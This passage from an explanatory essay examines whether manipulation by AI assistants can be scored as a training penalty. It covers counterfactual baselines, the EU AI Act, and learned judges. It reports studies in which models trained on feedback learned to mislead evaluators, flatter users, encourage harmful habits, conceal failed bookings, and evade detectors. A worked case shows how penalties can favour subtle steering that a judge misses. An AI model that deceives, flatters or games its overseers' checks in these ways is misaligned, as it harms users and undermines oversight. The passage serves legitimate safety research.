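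The other option is to ask users afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. This avoids predicting their reaction, but successful brainwashing would also pass, because the person judging the change is the one whose mind was changed. The savings user might approve of the move to 50% because they still believe the one-sided account that led to it. A penalty on changes that users regret would therefore discourage clumsy manipulation but not manipulation whose effects last.

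Showing users what the reply left out before asking for their verdict would help. The developer would then be comparing the users' choice with what they endorse when better informed, which is close to Tarsney's test and has the same drawbacks.

### What experiments can estimate

Apart from the starting state, these baselines describe things that didn't happen. The savings user read the reply, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. A researcher can't retest the user without the reply either, because they have already read it.

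A randomized trial can estimate how much a reply changes users' beliefs on average, but not how much it changes each user's. Suppose a developer sends the reply to 500 randomly chosen users and withholds it from 500 others, and the groups' average confidence in a claim is then 50% and 35%. Because chance decided who received the reply, the 15-point gap estimates its average effect. The average effect would also be 15 points if the reply raised half the users' confidence by 40 points and lowered the other half's by 10, and the trial wouldn't reveal which users were which.

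Tarsney proposes comparing people's baseline choices, their choices after seeing an AI's output, and the choices they endorse in the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. Evaluators would repeat this with many people and questions. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work and calls this kind of evaluation "not remotely realistic to do at scale", partly because companies can cheaply produce many variants of a model.

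Scoring individual replies would take far more readers. Suppose users' final shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two replies at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each reply then needs about 250 readers, so a training run with 100,000 replies would need 25 million readings. Those readings would measure only effects on choices, not what readers would endorse after reflection.

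A developer would therefore have to run a smaller study and train a model to predict the results for new replies. Tarsney suggests something similar for "defensive systems", AI systems that flag misleading statements and add context. Developers could reward such a system for statements that move people toward the conclusions they reach after sustained inquiry. They might need to collect the data only once per generation of AI models. They could also use the same data to train a predictor of M, though its errors might be as large as those in the recommender experiment.

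### Why the choice of baseline is a value judgment

Even a perfect trial measures an effect only relative to what the control group received. In Akbulut's health experiments, for example, the chatbot under non-explicit steering strengthened fewer views than the control group's flip cards did, but it might have seemed persuasive compared with a control group that read nothing.

Carroll and colleagues raise this question about recommender systems in their 2023 review of manipulation. Without a given recommender, users could see random recommendations, posts in order of date or a competitor's recommendations, or they could have no platform at all. Without the AI model, the savings user might search the web, ask another chatbot or talk to a relative who loves risky funds. Each alternative would lead to a different amount of drift.

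The review also raises the question of what to do if users would naturally have moved to the political left or right, or become more polarized. Suppose they would have become 10 points more polarized without an assistant. If the baseline is this natural change, an assistant that keeps their views where they started gets a penalty of 10 points, and one that lets the polarization happen gets none. Using the starting state as the baseline reverses the penalties. The developer's choice of baseline is therefore a decision about which assistant is better, although the formula doesn't show it. Farquhar and colleagues have proposed removing a model's incentive to influence selected parts of the user's state, but someone still has to select those parts.

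Harm also has to be measured against a baseline, so counting only changes that hurt people doesn't avoid the problem. The review cites a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. On this definition, whether the savings reply harmed the user depends partly on how the market performs afterward. The definition can therefore classify good advice as harmful and miss a deceptive reply that happened to leave the user better off.

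People also disagree about what counts as harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of donors, partly because people rarely change defaults. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would call it harmful because it bypasses people's deliberation. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues suggest that playing on someone's fears to dissuade them from doing something dangerous might not be manipulative. But for safety reasons, the researchers would still want to know about such behavior, even when it benefits the person. A penalty that applied only to harmful manipulation would allow a model to use these tactics whenever the scorer expected them to help.

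### The version in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines a counterfactual with a harm condition. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
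- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

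The ban doesn't require intent. It can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques because they raised its reward in training on human feedback. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot meant to keep people healthy. The ban can still apply if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack.

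Authorities normally decide what people would otherwise have done by considering an "average" individual in the group that the system affects. They can examine particular people's cases instead when the manipulation is highly personalized. The "average" standard comes from EU consumer law, where officials use their own judgment, not a statistical measure, to decide how a typical consumer would react. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts the consumer's decision.

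The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of significant harm, based on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually don't qualify. The Commission also says the prohibitions should be read narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

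In the savings example, the user made a decision they would not otherwise have made, since they would have stopped at 35%. But moving to 50% probably wouldn't significantly harm someone thirty years from retirement, so the ban wouldn't apply even if the assistant had hidden the fund's fees to get them there. The ban might apply if the user needed the money next spring.

Authorities can act when harm is likely, before anyone has been harmed. But they assess a system in use, with evidence of its effects on people, while a trainer has to score each reply before any user has acted on it. If an authority later finds that a chatbot led people into ruinous investments, the developer can't tell from that finding which of the 100,000 replies in training caused the behavior.

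If all sixteen replies to a question fall below the threshold for harm, they all score zero, and the penalty has no effect on that question, however manipulative some of the replies are. A developer could get finer scores by having another model estimate how likely each reply is to cause significant harm, but M would then depend on that model's estimates.

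## Human or model judgment in place of a definition

Every score considered so far starts from an attempt to define manipulation. A developer could object that no definition is needed. People can recognize a rude reply without an exact definition of rudeness, and a model trained on enough of their labels learns to recognize one too. If people can also recognize manipulation, the developer can collect their labels instead of writing a definition.

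A classifier trained on those verdicts then supplies the score:

M(x, y) = P(a judge calls y manipulative | x, y)

P is the classifier's estimated probability of that verdict. A trainer can compute P for every reply, and P separates manipulation from advice wherever the judges do.

A classifier trained on human judgments of manipulation copies the judges' mistakes. Suppose 90% of judges would spot a crude guilt trip, 20% would spot a skillful omission, and 20% would wrongly suspect a blunt but honest reply. A classifier that predicts the judges perfectly would score the guilt trip 0.9 and the other two replies 0.2 each. A penalty based on these scores would be the same for the omission and the honest reply, so it would not steer the model toward the honest one.

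Manipulation is harder to learn from labels than rudeness because readers notice when a reply is rude, but a reply that successfully manipulates them often seems helpful.

### Whether there is an exact concept to learn

Byrnes's essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, gives reasons to doubt that there is one exact concept of manipulation. If there were, and the labels all referred to it, noise in them would be less of a worry, since a classifier might recover the concept from enough examples.

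The argument begins with how people think about free will. According to Byrnes, people tend to treat their own surprise as a property of whatever surprised them, so a person or animal seems to contain a source of unpredictability. If its unpredictable movements keep ending in the same result, people say that it wants that result. For example, someone watching a coffee drinker can't predict the hand's exact path but expects the mug to reach the mouth. People apply the same model to themselves, and so picture a self that acts freely and whose wants have no cause.

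On this view, manipulation means that a person's action traces back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and another person presses it, people intuitively see Bob as the real cause and the other person as his instrument. They assign blame the same way, holding someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery.

However, desires have causes, including biology, circumstances and what other people have said. Byrnes gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases, which can make a hungry person feel slightly "puppeteered". The better an observer can predict someone's choices, the less sense it makes to ask whether those choices began with the person. An AI that could predict the savings user well could foresee the decision that would follow from either the honest reply or the manipulative one, so the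 intuitive picture would give it no way to distinguish the two.

Byrnes also thinks "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval. People who become good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes's example is the self-help title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which doesn't mention manipulation. An AI with a rule against manipulation might likewise keep influencing people and call it all counsel.

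This is a plausible account of how people use the words, but it doesn't rule out an exact concept. One reader described deception without mentioning free will: one party says something false or incomplete, the other forms a wrong belief and acts on it, and the action serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes replied that a particular case need not involve free will, even if people's general idea of manipulation does. Byrnes still guesses that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none useful for AI alignment, but asks readers only to be open to that possibility. Byrnes is almost certain that a mathematical definition of a sock could be found, although nobody can give one now, but is less confident about manipulation.

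Another reader argued that an exact concept probably does exist, because any general intelligence would need it internally. A capable system solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a general-purpose part. One part could often reach its subgoal faster by overwriting another part's subgoal to make that part help. A system whose parts did this constantly would fail at anything complicated, so a capable system's parts need some way to work together without manipulating one another. The reader guessed that different intelligent systems would develop much the same way of doing this, but admitted that the argument doesn't indicate what the concept is.

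Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. If the mind had separate parts, the part that handled drying might delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks the mind isn't divided this way, so this doesn't happen. A person concentrating on the sweater still has the evening in mind, much as someone examining one corner of a painting interprets it in light of the whole.

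The reader replied that a drying part would be more likely to take over attention that other goals need, and that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people later notice the failure and learn from it. The only lesson Byrnes draws for AI is that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind, drop ideas that would bother the supervisor, and learn from its lapses.

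Byrnes's argument is more convincing than the reader's when applied to a training penalty. Parts of one mind share an overall goal, but an assistant rewarded for approval may not share the goal of a user who wants good advice. Even if the reader is right, a trainer can't turn a concept that nobody can write down into a formula. Byrnes's lesson also relies on what the supervisor would object to, which is a form of learned judgment.

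### Leaving borderline cases to the user

Some of Byrnes's readers thought judgment would be enough without a definition. One proposed that users tell an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. An AI that likes pink ponies might then disclose that it intends to keep presenting futures with ponies favorably, and the user could allow or forbid this.

Another reader objected that an AI that still wanted ponies would look for effective ways to influence the user that the user doesn't count as manipulation. An outside observer might call the result severe manipulation even though the user never would. The AI might also steer the user away from asking about it.

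The two readers were imagining different AIs. The first assumed an AI that sincerely wants to follow the instruction, which would make disclosure valuable. A developer who is still training a model can't assume this, because the penalty is supposed to help produce that kind of model. The second reader also noted that the ponies could stand for positive human feedback, which many models are rewarded for.

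Byrnes raises a slower version of the same worry about a future brain-like AI. If the AI learns what is acceptable from human judgment and culture while also influencing them, the standard can drift toward whatever the AI was already doing. Byrnes declines to comment on language models, but there is some experimental evidence from these models on a simpler question, whether training on people's judgments makes those judgments worse.

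### Judges who are misled themselves

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reading questions and programming problems. For each reading question, a small language model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Another small model wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning and hired people to judge 250 outputs per task from before training and 250 from after.

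The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). The ten programming judges had ten minutes and could run the code. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

The reading model was trained twice, with different reward models. One imitated human verdicts on this task, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which approximated how the judges checked code. The table shows how training changed the judges' verdicts. A false positive is a wrong output that a judge accepted as correct.

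| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, picked out quotations that helped its case and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' tests even when it was wrong. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

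However, the study has a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts critique based on the study's code, found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each story during training. In 86–88% of cases, this was too little to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the story at all. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn reward only by giving answers that sounded convincing.

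The critics reran the version with the general reward, but supplied the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared. It also disappeared when they withheld the full story again and kept the other changes, although accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the original effect was fragile. The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

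Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges can't check everything. Their paper doesn't mention that information was missing, and the false positive rates above are a poor guide to what ordinary training does. But the flawed setup resembles the situation of someone judging manipulation. A judge of the savings reply can check the fund's fees and returns but has no full account of the user's life, and may have to go by how reasonable the advice sounds. A modern model could read the stories in this study in seconds, which would help with reading questions but wouldn't supply the missing facts.

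Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe like the one described earlier. The probe did little better than chance on their model, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What ratings missed in April 2025

The critics accepted that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and pointed out that this had already happened in products trained on users' ratings. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

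The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had not separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about users.

Before the launch, automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

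This episode gives some support to the idea that judgment can work without a definition. The testers had no checklist, yet they noticed a problem that didn't show up in any of the numbers. But they had formed an impression of the model as a whole over many conversations, and it was too vague for them to identify which replies were at fault. To serve as M, their judgment would have needed to be specific to each reply.

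OpenAI's numbers for individual replies came partly from the users being flattered. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret a conversation, provided they realize something went wrong.

### Real conversations and how users rated them

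The largest study of such conversations suggests that users often don't realize it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, which it defines as a person coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This overlaps with manipulation but also covers users who freely hand their decisions to the model.

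A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
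|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the model | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Reality distortion came mostly from the model agreeing with what users already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. In some severe cases, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that they were right. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part, asking what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepting the answer.

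If this scale were used as a penalty, much of the score would cancel out in training, because the severe levels of the second and third types describe what the user does. If a user has been leaving every decision to the model for fifty messages, that is equally true whichever of sixteen possible replies comes next.

The judge's accuracy is also hard to assess. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If the true rate of severe reality distortion is 1 in 1,300, a judge that wrongly rated one in a thousand harmless conversations as severe would produce more false alarms than correct detections. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

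The researchers applied the same scale to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that certain harms had actually happened. These included cases where users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and came back to say it hadn't sounded like them, and cases where users seemed to have adopted value judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

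This evidence is limited because people who leave ratings may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, it is a strong reason not to use immediate ratings to detect manipulation. Checking later whether users had regrets would catch some of the badly advised messages but miss the false beliefs.

A better-informed judge would still have only the conversation to go on. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If the model simply agrees, it may distort the user's view of the relationship, or the partner may really be manipulative, and the judge has heard only the user's side. Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about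 the illness, but this is harmful only if the doctor doesn't act in the patient's interests. A penalty on potential alone would therefore penalize a model even when it acts in the user's interests.

The judge also sees only one conversation at a time. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from following users across conversations. Suppose the savings user asks for advice every week, and each reply raises the share in the risky fund by half a percentage point. No single conversation looks alarming, but after a year the share has risen from 20% to 46%. Anthropic acknowledges that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

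### Guides to judgment and scores

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations. It accepts that this makes behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate, and considers rules better when errors would be severe or judgment may not be reliable enough. Applying its standard for manipulation also requires judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a particular appeal to emotion is accurate and relevant.

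OpenAI's *Model Spec* is also a guide. It includes a commitment against targeted or large-scale manipulation but does not specify how many points to subtract from a reply that plays on someone's loneliness. Such documents can still affect training, since OpenAI considers whether replies follow the *Model Spec* when it chooses reward signals, and Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses. The person or model applying the document then sets the penalty.

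Companies also test finished models. Before the GPT-4o rollback, the OpenAI tests that could stop a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception more to track progress. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measurement or the testers' impressions.

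The table separates the guides from the measurements.

| Standard or test | What it produces | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Guidance, no number | Any reply |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Guidance, no number | Any reply |
| Expert testing at OpenAI | An overall impression | A whole model |
| Sycophancy test before release | A score | A whole model |
| Severity scale of Sharma and colleagues | One of four levels | A conversation |
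| Cue judge of Akbulut and colleagues | Yes or no for each of eight cues | A reply |

Of these, only the cue judge scores individual replies, as a penalty requires.

Sharma and colleagues also built a judge that rates single replies. To test it, they had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers, for example by asking a model to settle a moral question for the user. They kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 labeled each reply as disempowering or not. It was to label a reply disempowering if it gave a direct verdict on the moral question, but not if it turned the user back to their own values.

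The researchers then used these labels to check a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If a fraction p of the replies to a prompt are disempowering, and the reward model always scores those below the others, this method selects a disempowering reply only when all N are disempowering. For independent draws, the probability of that is pᴺ, or about 0.4% with p = 0.5 and N = 8.

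With the actual reward model, the share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell substantially as N grew. The prompts were not typical of ordinary use, but the result casts doubt on the hope that a model will learn this distinction from general preference labels. A developer would need labels for the specific behavior.

Those labels were unreliable. When the researchers reviewed them, they found replies that the judge had labeled differently for no apparent reason. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice, and the judge labeled them differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

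## What a penalty on detected manipulation selects for

If adding "but you know best" is enough for a reply to avoid the penalty, training will make the phrase more common without changing the advice. Something similar can happen whenever a judge detects some kinds of manipulation better than others. A penalty lowers the reward for behavior the judge detects, and training moves the model toward the remaining behavior that earns the most reward. That may be honest advice or manipulation that the judge misses.

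### A worked case

Imagine that an assistant can answer the savings user in four ways. It can lie about the fund's past losses, steer the user by describing only the fund's good years, answer honestly, or send a bland reply that recommends nothing. M is 1 if the judge flags the reply and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge flags a kind of reply at rate q, the average total for that kind is:

R = r − λ · q

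The table gives invented task rewards and flag rates, and the resulting totals at four penalty weights. The judge flags nine in ten lies, one in ten steering replies, and one in twenty honest replies.

| Reply | Task reward r | Flag rate q | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −3.60 | −8.10 |
| Subtle steering | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
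| Honest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bland | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The lie scores highest when λ is below 0.125, steering when λ is between 0.125 and 6, and the bland reply when λ is above 6. The honest reply never scores highest on its own, but at exactly 6 it ties with steering and the bland reply, at 0.2 each.

A larger penalty can't fix this because of the false alarms. Each extra point of λ lowers the steering reply's score by 0.1 and the honest reply's by 0.05, which narrows the gap between them by only 0.05. Closing the gap of 0.3 takes six points, and by then the false alarms have eliminated the honest reply's lead over the bland one.

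Catching more of the steering helps, and so does reducing false alarms. If the judge flags 30% of steering replies instead of 10%, the honest reply scores highest at any λ between 1.2 and 6. If the judge still flags only 10% of steering replies but false alarms fall from 5% to 2%, the honest reply scores highest at any λ between 3.75 and 15. Catching every lie instead of nine in ten doesn't help the honest reply, because the lie already scored lower than steering.

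A developer can also discard flagged replies instead of subtracting points for them. Ten of every hundred lies then stay in the training data with their full reward of 0.9, along with ninety of every hundred steering replies at 0.8. The model trains on fewer lies, but being flagged doesn't lower a reply's reward. The developer also has no λ to adjust, so an honest reply at 0.5 can't overtake steering unless the filter removes nearly all the steering replies.

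Changing the numbers shows what the argument depends on:

- The task reward has to pay more for manipulation than for honesty. If the honest reply earned 0.8 and steering 0.5, honesty would win at any λ from about 0.12 to 12.
- A subtler form of manipulation has to exist and still pay. If the only alternatives to honesty were the lie and the bland reply, honesty would win from about 0.47 to 6.
- The judge has to catch the subtler form less often. If it caught 90% of steering as well as 90% of lies, honesty would again win from about 0.47 to 6.
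- The model has to produce the subtler form often enough for training to reinforce it. If only one reply in 10,000 steers the user, a group of sixteen replies will include one about once in 625 prompts.

Where any of these fails, a moderate penalty can work as intended. Whether they hold for real models is a question for experiments.

### Training on simulated users' approval

The main experiment comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It is two years old, and its main model, Llama 3 8B, was small even then. The researchers trained this model to win approval from users played by other language models. In each round it held 160 conversations, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained it to imitate the ten best-rated conversations and avoid the ten worst-rated.

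The feedback was gameable, meaning the model could get better feedback in ways that didn't serve the user. The table describes the four settings and what the model learned when all the users gave gameable feedback.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit |
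| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | To say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | Isn't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about an issue in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

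The model had been through safety training and at first showed almost no harmful behavior in most settings, but it learned these behaviors within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned them.

Some of these results depended on unrealistic users. In action advice, the simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is artificial but argue that a few such users may be enough. They tested this in therapy talk by making only some users gameable.

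Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified gameable users from a background note describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes instead described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue, and the model learned to tell them apart even faster. When nothing distinguished the users at the start, the model had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

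A judge that reads only a sample of conversations may miss the gameable users entirely. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations will include one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples will include none.

### What safety data and filters changed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. The added examples taught the model how to behave in general, but it still earned high ratings for encouraging the habits of users whose feedback could be gamed.

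The other remedy was a filter. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and flagged harmful ones. The researchers compared four versions:

- The judge answered a general question about whether the assistant's behavior was harmful, and the researchers discarded what it flagged.
- The judge worked from a written set of principles, and the researchers again discarded what it flagged.
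- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The judge answered the general question, but the researchers added the flagged conversations to the examples to avoid.

Only the last version trains the model against what the judge detects, as a penalty does. The other three remove examples without penalizing the behavior.

The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best. Training against flagged conversations didn't reliably do better than discarding them, and combining it with the five-point scale didn't give the advantages of both.

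In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example with questions about whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who changes their mind never finds out that the tool failed. The unfiltered model had sometimes done this too, so the filter didn't create the behavior. By removing the lies, the filter left this behavior as one of the highest-reward options, much as the penalty does in the worked case.

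The judge could see that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, so missing information doesn't explain why it still passed many of the nudges. Similarly, in action advice, the conversations that passed the filter still contained a lot of subtle encouragement.

The results were different for therapy talk and political questions. The filter removed most of the bad examples, and what remained looked mostly harmless. The model still produced harmful replies throughout training, and the filter kept discarding a large share of them. Williams and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the behavior from borderline cases. This is a separate weakness of filtering, because the model learned harmful behavior from the conversations that passed even though the judge was right about most individual conversations.

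### Signs that a developer might look for

A developer may not be able to spot the problem by reading the model's written reasoning. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. One user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was so tired that he feared losing his job. The model reasoned that a small dose would protect his income and that it had a duty to support him when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but it reasoned about the dangers of relapse when they described him as open to other ways of handling stress.

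Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. Even if it doesn't, a judge that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found good ones.

Standard tests revealed little of the manipulation. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed, even when every user had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to change the models' behavior in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

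A judge reading conversations from the training setting recognized the overt harm in therapy talk and political questions. This kind of check is available mainly to the developer, because outsiders rarely have the conversations or know which users to imitate.

### Real users and other models

The experiment had no real users, but a study from Meta did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on the predicted reactions increased users' actual Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

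Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although both were still part of the reward. The model became bubblier, and when the weight on reactions was too high, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave hearts when they say goodbye, so this was an easy way to get them.

The study shows that a large company has trained a chatbot on public feedback that can be gamed, and that the model learned to raise that feedback without becoming more useful, though few people would call a cheerful goodbye manipulation. The model used to predict reactions also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to counteract this.

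In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four settings from the 2024 experiment with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the users gameable and trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Their models are no newer than those in the original study, so nobody has yet shown how a current frontier model would behave in these settings.

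Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation, but more in action advice and political questions, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Much of the difference came from the instructions. When the researchers changed the action-advice prompts to describe the model as a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did.

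In therapy conversations, the protection came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so very little. Eshuijs and colleagues explain this by which replies each training method can reinforce. Their algorithm compared five replies to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only what the model already tended to write. The 2024 method picked the ten best of 160 conversations, which gives a single rare, harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data.

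Larger models in therapy conversations also found honest ways to earn high ratings. For example, asking the user questions raised the reward whether or not the advice was harmful. In the worked case, this corresponds to a higher task reward for the honest reply, which reduces the difference in reward that a penalty has to offset. But Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test any penalties or filters, and their simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second model.

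### When an imperfect detector produces honesty

Lies are easier to study than manipulation because researchers can build cases where they know the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025) created about 65,000 such cases for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant can either admit the problem or deny it.

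Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on the model's activations to detect lies. They then simulated a cheap evaluator who likes lies that go unnoticed and a careful one who checks whatever the probe flags. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the evaluators preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the assistant.

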